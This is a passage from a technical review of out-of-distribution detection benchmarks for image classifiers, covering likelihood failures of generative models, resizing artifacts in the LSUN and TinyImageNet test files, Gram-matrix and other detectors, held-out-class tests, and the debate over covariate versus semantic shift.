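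The CIFAR-100 figure is also too high because Serrà and colleagues took the ID scores from the images that Glow had trained on. When they used new CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, AUROC was 61.8% instead of about 50%. With PixelCNN++, AUROC was 51.4% for new CIFAR-10 images and only 53.5% for CIFAR-100.

Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with new ID images and the PNG compressor. They also tried subtracting the log-likelihood of a Glow model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, and using only the last of Glow's three stages, which carries more information about overall shape.

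| OOD set, with CIFAR-10 as ID set | Likelihood (%) | PNG correction (%) | Tiny Images correction (%) | Last stage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8 | 75.4 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| LSUN | 69.3 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 60.0 |

Part of the drop from the earlier figures comes from using a different compressor. Serrà and colleagues had reported 78.7% on SVHN and 68.3% on CIFAR-100 with PNG, so using new in-distribution images probably mattered more for CIFAR-100.

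The Tiny Images correction helped on all three sets, as the shared-features explanation predicts, but CIFAR-100 remained hard. The PNG correction also worsened detection with SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, lowering AUROC from 98.3% to 74.4%. This drop is expected if the correction strongly favours complex images.

### Would a perfect model make the same mistake?

Some researchers think the models' densities may be fine and the rule "low likelihood means unfamiliar" is wrong. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the point where every coordinate is zero, but a random draw has a log density about 1,536 nats lower. Almost all draws land far from the peak, in a region called the typical set, where the density is lower but the volume is vastly larger.

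*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed this as the cause of the reversal. If this is right, even an accurate model could give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and a detector should flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple two-sided test of this kind on single images. With Glow, it reached 84.5% on SVHN but only 57.6% on CIFAR-100. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that such a test can't separate datasets whose likelihoods are similar.

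Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blamed errors in the estimated density. If photographs like CIFAR-10's almost never include cropped house numbers, the true density of such images should be close to zero, and a good enough model would not show the reversal. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of such an error, in which a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters has its peak in the empty space between them.

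Kirichenko and colleagues' results fit well with estimation error as the explanation. They proved that for any bounded density, there is another with the same values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any chosen set of other images. Fitting the training images therefore doesn't determine how a model scores SVHN images, and the network's design strongly influences those scores. The researchers also successfully trained flows to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and SVHN low likelihood, so the networks can represent the correct order. The neighbouring-pixel account can then explain which errors the models make.

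The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the true density of photographs. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also started from the typical set and argued that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated. The failure can come partly from the model and partly from the detection rule, because a real model has estimation errors and its highest-density images can still be atypical of its own samples.

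Better density estimates would not guarantee detection of every kind of unfamiliar image. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about the OOD images. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when the ID and OOD distributions never overlap. They also found conditions that make learning possible. For example, if a known minimum distance separates the two distributions, a detector can succeed given enough training examples, although the number needed may depend on the distribution.

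## The same detectors on differently resized images

Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured how much a detector's results depend on resizing alone. They shrank the same 10,000 LSUN test photographs with four of Pillow's methods and ran four detectors on each version. Each detector kept the same network and in-distribution (ID) images, so only the resizing method can explain a change in its results. The nearest-neighbour version is grainy, while the other three methods smooth out the grain by averaging pixels.

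### One set of photographs, resized four ways

The detectors all used a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One was the softmax baseline. Another was the energy score, which replaces the top class probability with

$$\log \sum_j \exp f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the logit for class $j$. Adding 1 to every logit raises this score by 1 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy score also uses the overall size of the logits.

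The Gram-matrix detector compares patterns of activity inside the network with those from the training images. The fourth detector, AMP, is Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own. Its network takes a random training image, called an anchor, and the difference between the test image and the anchor. AMP repeats this with several anchors and lowers the network's confidence if the predictions disagree.

The table gives FPR95, the share of LSUN images that each detector accepted as CIFAR images.

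| ID set | Detector | Nearest-neighbour (%) | Bilinear (%) | Bicubic (%) | Lanczos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax baseline | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax baseline | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
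| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the Gram-matrix detector accepted 1.8% of the grainy pictures and 46% to 49% of the smooth ones, although both versions show the same rooms and buildings. The softmax baseline accepted 41.5% of the grainy pictures and 45% to 48% of the smooth ones. The two detectors did about equally well on smooth pictures, so the Gram-matrix detector's advantage came from the grain.

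The softmax score was less robust with CIFAR-100, where it accepted 11 to 15 points more of the smooth pictures than of the grainy ones. The gap was about 30 points for the energy score and nearly 40 for the Gram-matrix detector. So a detector that hardly responds to grain with one ID set can respond to it much more strongly with another.

The resizing method also changed which detector performed best. Gram matrices performed best on the grainy images with both in-distribution sets, and AMP did on all the smooth ones. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, Gram matrices dropped from first to last on the images resized with bicubic and Lanczos interpolation.

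The averages printed beside these results don't match the four columns. With CIFAR-10, the printed averages put Gram matrices (25.6%) ahead of energy (30.4%), but the columns average 35.8% and 32.0%, which puts energy ahead. A single missing column can't explain the difference, because the Gram-matrix detector would need a negative FPR95 in it. The 98.4% AUROC for energy on the grainy pictures with CIFAR-10 also looks like a misprint, because it is close to 98.6%, the highest value possible with an FPR95 of 28.6%. The individual FPR95 figures are more reliable than the averages, but they have no measure of spread, so gaps of two or three points between the smooth versions mean little.

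### Why Gram matrices respond to grain

The detector comes from Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. Each layer of an image network contains many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. Put the channels of layer $l$ into a matrix $F_l$, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

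$$G_l = F_l F_l^{\top}.$$

The entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their values at each position. It is large if the two patterns tend to appear strongly in the same places. Sastry and Oore also compute versions by raising every value to a power $p$ of up to 10 before multiplying, then taking the $p$-th root of the sum. This gives strong responses more weight.

For each class, the detector records the lowest and highest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class. If the network calls a new picture a dog, the detector checks the picture's entries against the dog ranges. An entry inside its range adds nothing to the total. An entry above the range adds

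$$\frac{\text{value} - \max}{|\max|},$$

and the rule for an entry below the range is similar. The detector adds up these deviations within each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average on held-out ID images, and adds the layers together. It flags pictures with a large total. None of this requires any out-of-distribution (OOD) images, whereas ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector used some for tuning.

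Here is an invented layer with two channels and four positions, in which channel $a$ responds to fine grain and channel $b$ to edges.

| Picture | Channel $a$ | Channel $b$ | Entry $aa$ | Entry $ab$ | Entry $bb$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth kitchen | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Grainy kitchen | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the network classifies both pictures as dogs, the highest values among the training dogs were 0.2, 0.25 and 3, and the minimums were low enough that the smooth kitchen stays within all three ranges. Its deviation is then 0. The grainy kitchen's deviation is (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4 for the first entry and (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 for the second, for a total of 7. The detector flags the grainy kitchen and accepts the smooth one, though neither picture shows a dog.

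Each entry is a sum over positions, so rearranging the positions would leave the matrix unchanged. A Gram matrix captures which textures a picture contains but little about their layout, which is why programs that copy the style of a painting onto a photograph also use it. Early layers respond to small patches, where grain is most visible. Channels in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the picture, so their Gram matrices can still carry information about objects. But when Sastry and Oore built detectors from one block of layers at a time, the early blocks separated the datasets much better than the late ones in every combination they tried.

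Their results with ResNet-34 fit this explanation. The table shows their detection rates converted to FPR95, with the softmax baseline before each arrow and the Gram-matrix detector after it.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10 as ID set (%) | CIFAR-100 as ID set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 50.2 → 0.4 | 81.2 → 3.4 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 59.0 → 1.3 | 79.6 → 5.2 |
| LSUN (crop) | 51.4 → 10.2 | 81.3 → 35.2 |
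| TinyImageNet (crop) | 53.6 → 3.3 | 75.7 → 11.5 |
| SVHN | 49.5 → 2.4 | 79.7 → 19.2 |
| The other CIFAR set | 66.7 → 67.1 | 80.9 → 87.8 |

The detector was nearly perfect on the resized sets but no better than the softmax baseline at telling the two CIFAR sets apart. The CIFAR sets were shrunk in the same way, so they differ mainly in content. Sastry and Oore acknowledged that their method does poorly when the OOD images closely resemble the training images. The detector also did worse on the crops, which were not shrunk, than on the resized images, even though the released crop files have a black frame.

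Texture photographs were also harder to detect. Averaged over two network designs, the detector accepted 14.7% of close-up texture photographs as CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.5% of LSUN pictures. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 31.5% and 2.8%. Grain from resizing explains this order better than unusual materials in the LSUN scenes do. If the detector were mainly responding to those materials, pictures consisting entirely of unusual materials should have been at least as easy to detect.

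The two papers disagree about CIFAR-100. Anirudh and Thiagarajan report 38.7% for the grainy LSUN pictures, while Sastry and Oore report 3.4% for LSUN (resize). A likely reason is that Anirudh and Thiagarajan left out the step that divides each layer's deviation by its average, as they say they did in another comparison in the same paper. When Sastry and Oore tried the detector without that step, it accepted 2.0% of the LSUN (resize) images with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and 37.6% with CIFAR-100. Those figures are close to the 1.8% and 38.7% for Pillow's nearest-neighbour pictures, and far from the results for the smooth versions. This adds to the evidence that Liang's team used nearest-neighbour sampling, although a bilinear function without antialiasing might give similar numbers.

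### Original and replacement sets

Tack and colleagues ran a wider range of detectors on the released files and on their own properly shrunk replacements, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX). Several of these detectors learn from the CIFAR-10 pictures without class labels. Rotation prediction turns each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle, which it should do less accurately on unfamiliar pictures. A variant also trains the network to predict how far a picture has shifted sideways or vertically.

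Tack and colleagues' own method, CSI, trains a network to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and a recoloured one, and different vectors to different pictures. CSI treats a rotated copy as a different picture. It scores a new image as familiar if the image's vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as a training image's vector. The full score also includes a rotation-prediction term.

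These are the AUROC figures with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

| Detector | Class labels | LSUN (resize) (%) | LSUN (FIX) (%) | TinyImageNet (resize) (%) | ImageNet (FIX) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | No | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | No | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI | No | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| CSI | Yes | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |
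| Softmax baseline | Yes | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

On the LSUN sets, rotation prediction lost 11.5 points, CSI without labels lost 7.2, and the softmax baseline lost only 3.2. Because CSI's original score was close to 100%, its loss meant a large proportional rise in errors. The share of image pairs it put in the wrong order almost quadrupled, from 2.5% to 9.7%, while the baseline's share rose by about a third, from 9.3% to 12.5%.

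The three label-free methods ranked in the same order on the original and replacement sets, but rotation and shift prediction beat the ordinary classifier's softmax baseline on both original sets and lost to it on both replacements. Someone comparing only the original sets could have concluded that class labels were unnecessary for this task. Without labels, CSI still beat the baseline on the replacements, by 2.8 points on LSUN (FIX) and 5.9 on ImageNet (FIX), so its lead did not depend entirely on the faulty files.

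The label-free methods may have lost more because training without classes encourages a network to keep fine detail. CSI learns to distinguish every training picture from every other, whereas a classifier can ignore any detail that doesn't help it sort the pictures into ten classes. With labels added, CSI lost 4.2 points on LSUN instead of 7.2, but this is weak support for the explanation because the training and the score both changed.

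The replacement sets also contain different photographs, but Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested the effect of resizing alone on the softmax score. With the same photographs, the score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus LSUN fell from 94.0% on the grainy version to between 91.6% and 92.4% on the smooth ones. That loss of about two points is not far from the 3.2 points here. They did not test rotation prediction or CSI, so it is unknown how much of the change for those methods comes from the new photographs and how much from better resizing.

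### Step by step from the old test to the new one

Yang and colleagues reported much larger changes. On CIFAR-10 versus TinyImageNet, moving from the old test to their SC-OOD benchmark raised ODIN's FPR95 from 0.46% to 55.0% and the energy score's from 1.56% to 50.6%. The FPR95 of MCD, Yu and Aizawa's detector with two disagreeing classifiers, rose from 0.01% to 68.6%. They took this to mean that existing detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between datasets and ignore what the pictures show.

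But the move changed the set of images, the interpolation method, and the sorting of images into ID and OOD all at once. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues change them one at a time. Their results also include UDG, their own detector. UDG groups labelled and unlabelled training images by similarity. When one known class dominates a group, UDG adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. It trains the network to be unsure about the remaining unlabelled images.

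| Detector | Test images, nearest-neighbour (%) | Validation images, nearest-neighbour (%) | Validation images, bilinear (%) | The same, re-sorted by content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 0.01 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

The two middle columns differ only in interpolation method. Replacing nearest-neighbour with bilinear raised FPR95 by 35.6 points for ODIN, 25.4 for UDG, 22.8 for energy and only 2.4 for MCD. Whether Yang's team used a bilinear function with antialiasing hardly matters, because TinyImageNet images shrink only by half.

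Re-sorting raised FPR95 by 4.6 to 7.1 points. In this step, Yang and colleagues moved TinyImageNet pictures that show CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, from the OOD set to the ID set. The rise probably comes from the threshold, since accepting a TinyImageNet cat no longer counts as an error. The transferred pictures make up roughly a tenth of the new ID set, and if many of them get low scores, the threshold has to drop further to accept 95% of ID images. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, moved by half a point or less for every detector. Re-sorting therefore accounts for little of ODIN's decline, most of which came from the smoother pictures.

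The jump between the first two columns is harder to explain. TinyImageNet's test and validation images show the same 200 classes, so switching between them should have little effect on a detector. Yu and Aizawa trained MCD on unlabelled test images, so it could have learned to recognize those particular pictures. It accepted 59% of the validation pictures even though they were still grainy. Training on test images can't explain ODIN's rise of about 14 points, because ODIN used some of them only to choose two settings. If the two teams' resizing programs worked differently, the test files may have had stronger artifacts than the validation pictures that Yang's team shrank.

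The starting figures are also lower than they should be. The ODIN paper reported an FPR95 of 7.5% for this pair with a DenseNet, but Yang and colleagues, who say they used the released DenseNet models, got 0.46%. Whatever the reason, the full rise from 0.46% to 55.0% overstates how much interpolation alone contributed. The 35.6-point rise in the middle step is a better estimate for ODIN on this pair.

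The ranking of the four detectors reverses between the first column and the last. MCD falls from best to worst, UDG rises from worst to best, and ODIN and energy swap the middle places. UDG leads in the last column partly because it trained on unlabelled TinyImageNet images, but the order of the other three reverses even with UDG excluded.

### Which detector is best?

The same detection score can be more sensitive to resizing in one experiment than in another. In Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiment on CIFAR-10 versus LSUN, smoother pictures raised the energy score's FPR95 by 3 to 6 points. Yang and colleagues recorded a 23-point rise from the interpolation step on CIFAR-10 versus TinyImageNet. Judging by the amount of grain, the rise should have been larger on LSUN, because nearest-neighbour sampling leaves far more excess texture when images are reduced eightfold, as in LSUN, than when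 they are halved, as in TinyImageNet. The experiments used different network designs, photographs and separately trained models, and any of these could matter more than the formula for the score.

Yang and colleagues also tested detectors with a ResNet-18 on all six OOD sets in the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. On average, ODIN accepted fewer OOD images than the softmax baseline (52.0% against 58.3%), but its AUROC was much lower (82.0% against 89.3%). Something other than resizing, such as the network or its training, must explain at least part of the AUROC gap, because ODIN also trailed on SVHN (83.3% against 92.7%), whose 32 by 32 images didn't need to be shrunk. These results therefore don't establish that ODIN's earlier lead in AUROC was an artifact of bad resizing.

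*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on 16 dataset pairs, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the ID sets. All the detectors used a ResNet-34 trained with the same procedure, and none were tuned on OOD images. Without this tuning, ODIN kept its high temperature but did not adjust the image, and the Mahalanobis detector used only the network's last feature layer.

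| Comparison by AUROC | Wins with all training images | Wins with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over softmax baseline | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over softmax baseline | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that none of the methods is inherently better and that researchers had defined the task too broadly. The first conclusion is a little strong for full training sets, since 14 wins out of 16 is a fairly steady lead. Still, an author who tests on two or three pairs could rank the detectors in an order that other pairs would reverse.

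Two artificial datasets of points on a plane show how such reversals can happen without any image artifacts. In one, the OOD points lie far from the ID points and far from the line that separates the two ID classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from that line, so the softmax score ranks every OOD point as more familiar than every ID point, for an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%.

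In the other, the OOD points lie close to the dividing line, along with a few stray ID points. The classifier's confidence is low near the line, so the softmax score gets 100%. The distance detector gets only 32.5%, because the OOD points are close to the stray ID points, while many other ID points are widely scattered.

The 16 pairs can't show how often faulty resizing causes a reversal in practice, and a count of wins over all of them mixes three different groups. Six pairs use the ODIN team's resized TinyImageNet or LSUN files, which Tajwar's team downloaded in 2021, after Tack's team had reported the fault. Four use photographs of faces or objects that Tajwar's team shrank by a method they don't name. The other six, formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, needed no resizing for the test.

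The size of the training set changed the ranking even with the same test images. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on every ID image, but on only 3 when they were trained on a tenth of them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. The effect remained when both detectors' settings were tuned on OOD images, with Mahalanobis winning on 11 pairs with the full training set and 6 with the small one.

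## Tests on classes held out of one dataset, and what a detector should flag

Researchers can remove most differences in collection and resizing by taking the familiar and unfamiliar images from one dataset. They train a classifier on some of its classes and use the rest as the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. If the same people gathered all the images and shrank them with the same program, a detector can't separate the two groups by grain and has to rely on other differences between the classes.

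### CIFAR-80 versus CIFAR-20

Liang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-100, using 80 randomly chosen classes for training (CIFAR-80) and the other 20 as the OOD set (CIFAR-20). The table gives FPR95 for their three networks, with the softmax baseline before each arrow and ODIN after it.

| Network trained on CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 (%) | LSUN (resize) (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 → 81.1 | 84.9 → 45.9 |
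| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 80.4 → 78.3 | 81.9 → 49.0 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 82.4 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 51.2 |

The baseline did about equally badly on LSUN (resize) and the new CIFAR classes. ODIN lowered the error by 28 to 39 points on LSUN (resize), but by only 2 to 4 points on the new CIFAR classes. With the DenseNet, it raised AUROC from 77.5% to 91.8% on LSUN (resize) and from 76.6% to 77.8% on CIFAR-20.

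Poor tuning can't explain the small gain, because Liang's team tuned ODIN on images from each OOD set. The best temperature on LSUN (resize) was 1,000 for all three networks. On CIFAR-20 it was 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged, and the best adjustment to the image was at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step, so the tuned ODIN was almost the same as the plain softmax score.

Scenes might be easier to reject than new objects. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the DenseNet's logits for an apple, which is a training class, look much like its logits for a red pepper, which is not. A kitchen has no such close match among the CIFAR classes.

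But properly shrunk scenes are hard too. When Anirudh and Thiagarajan used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution (ID) set, their four detectors accepted 72% to 85% of the smooth LSUN pictures, close to ODIN's 81% on CIFAR-20. They didn't run ODIN in that experiment, and their networks were different, but most of ODIN's advantage on LSUN (resize) seems to have come from the grain rather than the scenes.

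### CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100

Pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a looser version of the same design, since the two sets have different classes but a common source. Anirudh and Thiagarajan compared five detectors on this pair using a ResNet-34, with each set serving in turn as the in-distribution data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID set: FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100 as ID set: FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
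|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 43.5 | 90.2 | 82.5 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 47.5 | 88.4 | 80.9 | 77.0 |
| ODIN | 58.0 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.4 | 88.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| Gram matrices | 59.8 | 83.6 | 83.1 | 74.5 |

The Gram-matrix detector came last in all four columns. But on CIFAR-10 versus grainy LSUN pictures, its FPR95 was 1.8%, compared with 28.6% for the energy detector.

Anirudh and Thiagarajan report results for five detectors with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, averaged over seven OOD sets, five of which are the ODIN team's files. The average FPR95 ranges from 24.4% for Mahalanobis, which used some outlier data, to 71.0% for energy. On CIFAR-10 images alone, the detectors differ much less, with FPR95 between 79.8% and 83.1%. The averages therefore show almost nothing about which detector best detects new kinds of object.

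ODIN did somewhat better in its own paper. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 57.1% to 47.2%, though AUROC rose by less than a point. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

These results are poor but well above chance. The pair is hard because the classes themselves are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for wolves, which look a lot like dogs.

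### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville proposed holding out a class as the standard test. For CIFAR-10, they trained classifiers on nine classes and treated the tenth as unfamiliar, repeating this for every class. They did the same with STL-10, a set of somewhat larger object photographs, and with five groups of closely related ImageNet classes: 12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. They had practical uses in mind for the narrow groups. For example, an app that identifies wild species should refer a species missing from its training data to an expert instead of naming a similar one.

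They reported average precision, because unfamiliar images are rare in these tests and AUROC ignores how rare they are.

| Dataset | Random guessing (%) | Softmax baseline (%) | ODIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Hounds | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

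These numbers are far below the 98% or 99% that ODIN scored on its own test sets, but much of the gap comes from the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images. Suppose a detector catches half of 1,000 unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of 9,000 familiar ones. It raises 500 correct alarms and 900 false ones, for a precision of 36%. With only 1,000 familiar images, the same detector would raise 100 false alarms, and its precision would be 83%. It is fairer to compare each score with the guessing column, and by that comparison the snakes and spiders are the worst cases.

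ODIN beat the softmax baseline by 0.6 to 3 points. Ahmed and Courville kept ODIN's settings fixed because they thought it unrealistic to tune a detector on the images it is meant to detect. Tuning might have increased the lead, although the CIFAR-20 result suggests not by much.

Scores for individual classes vary widely around the averages. On CIFAR-10, the softmax baseline reached 49.1% when deer were the new class but only 14.1% for automobiles, probably because trucks were still among the known classes. One spider, *Argiope aurantia*, scored 13.0%, which is below chance. The networks assigned it higher confidence than many of the spiders they had trained on, possibly because it is a garden spider and they classified it as another garden spider among the known classes.

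Changing the training helped more than changing the score. When Ahmed and Courville also trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to predict how far a picture had been rotated, average precision with the plain softmax score rose from 34.9% to 40.2%. They reasoned that a network has to learn something about an object's shape to predict the rotation. On the ImageNet groups, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

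They also tried masking a random square near the centre of each training picture. Accuracy on known classes rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They took this as a warning that better accuracy can come with worse detection. The warning is reasonable, but the half-point drop in average precision is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### What these tests can't rule out

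Classes from one dataset can still differ in ways that have nothing to do with the object. Ahmed and Courville noticed that photos of ringneck snakes, which are small, usually include somebody's hands, and photos of race cars usually include a race track. A detector could flag the hands or the track. They preferred repeating the test with each class held out in turn to using a single fixed split like CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20, because repetition makes one such quirk less likely to decide the result.

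Overlapping classes can also make these tests unreliable. Ahmed and Courville dropped a group of beetles because the leaf beetle and ladybug classes seemed to overlap, which would have meant that some beetles held out as new belonged to a class the model had trained on.

Even within one dataset, image processing can differ between classes. If the original pictures of one class tended to be larger, shrinking them to a common size could give them a slightly different texture. This seems a minor worry for CIFAR-10, because Ahmed and Courville's single-pixel model did hardly better than guessing on the held-out classes.

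The more serious limitation is that held-out classes are often similar to the known ones. A low score may mean that the detector relied on artifacts in earlier tests, or only that the classes look alike, as apples and peppers do. Testing how well a detector rejects very different images, such as kitchens, still requires kitchen images that have been shrunk without adding artifacts.

### Should a detector react to a change in appearance?

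All this assumes that a detector should flag new content. Ahmed and Courville agreed, arguing that an object recognizer's detector should react to semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift, such as a different camera or stronger compression. A recognizer that loses confidence whenever the setting changes has an undesirable bias towards the settings in its training pictures. They added that what counts as semantic depends on the task. A scene classifier should treat a bed in the middle of a kitchen as an anomaly, but an object recognizer should just label it a bed.

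The opposing view is that a detector should flag the classifier's mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe recent work on failure detection, which counts an image as in-distribution if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it doesn't. On this view, a blurred scan that leads to a wrong diagnosis is as dangerous as a scan of an unknown disease, and a warning is useful in both cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had earlier proposed much the same goal, a signal when a system performs badly on data unlike its training data.

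There is decent evidence that detection scores can give this kind of warning. Liang and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 80% of new CIFAR-10 images. The DenseNet classified about 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. The rejected images count as false alarms, yet the error rate among them was about twelve times as high.

Long, Zhang and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*. They used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick sketches. They trained networks to recognize 300 kinds of object in five of the styles, then showed them the same kinds in the sixth.

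| New style | Accuracy on known styles (%) | Accuracy on new style (%) | Softmax AUROC for detecting new style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sketches | 69.4 | 14.5 | 80.4 |
| Infographics | 73.9 | 21.9 | 76.2 |
| Clip art | 70.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 |

The softmax score behaved as a failure detector should, at least in these three cases. It flagged images in the new style when the classifier was often wrong about them, and rarely did when the classifier was still accurate. A detector that measured distances to the nearest training images had an AUROC of 73.7% on clip art, so it would have rejected many pictures that the network recognized.

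Ahmed and Courville could accept the clip-art result, since the detector didn't flag known objects in a new style. For the sketches, they could reply that the classifier should be fixed. That is the right goal for training, but it doesn't help someone relying today on a system that misclassifies six sketches in seven. I think a deployed system should still detect its failures, but Ahmed and Courville have the better argument about benchmarks that claim to measure the recognition of new objects.

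Neither side's argument justifies using the resized LSUN images as a test. Both sides want a detector to flag a kitchen, because a CIFAR classifier's answer for it is always wrong. But a detector that flags the kitchen because of the grain left by poor resizing will miss a kitchen photograph that was resized properly.

The two goals can also conflict during training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of extra images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han propose a metric,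 Outlier-Aware Accuracy, meant to account for this conflict between coping with covariate shift and detecting it.

### Separating the two shifts on ImageNet

Later researchers studied this question with ImageNet, whose classes are organized in WordNet, a tree of word meanings that makes it easier to tell whether a class is new. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000 training classes, as the ID set and looked for new classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those 1,000 came. Both were collected the same way, so covariate shift should be small.

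Most of the work was removing classes. They removed every class above or below a known one in the WordNet tree, because a class such as "frozen dessert" contains pictures of ice cream, a known class. They removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand to avoid pairs that people can't tell apart, such as violas and violins, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled pictures. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

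Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 network designs and found that the newer detectors barely improved on the softmax baseline at noticing new classes. The newer detectors were also more sensitive than the baseline to covariate shift. To compare the effects of new classes and covariate shift fairly, they matched images from their set with images from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, sculptures and so on. They based the matches on each image's distance to the nearest training image, using features from a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, the newer detectors picked out the ImageNet-R images better than the photographs of new classes.

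They also applied detectors to networks with random, untrained weights, and the detectors still responded strongly to covariate shift. These networks had not been trained to distinguish classes, so a detector can score well on a test with covariate shift without recognizing what the pictures show.

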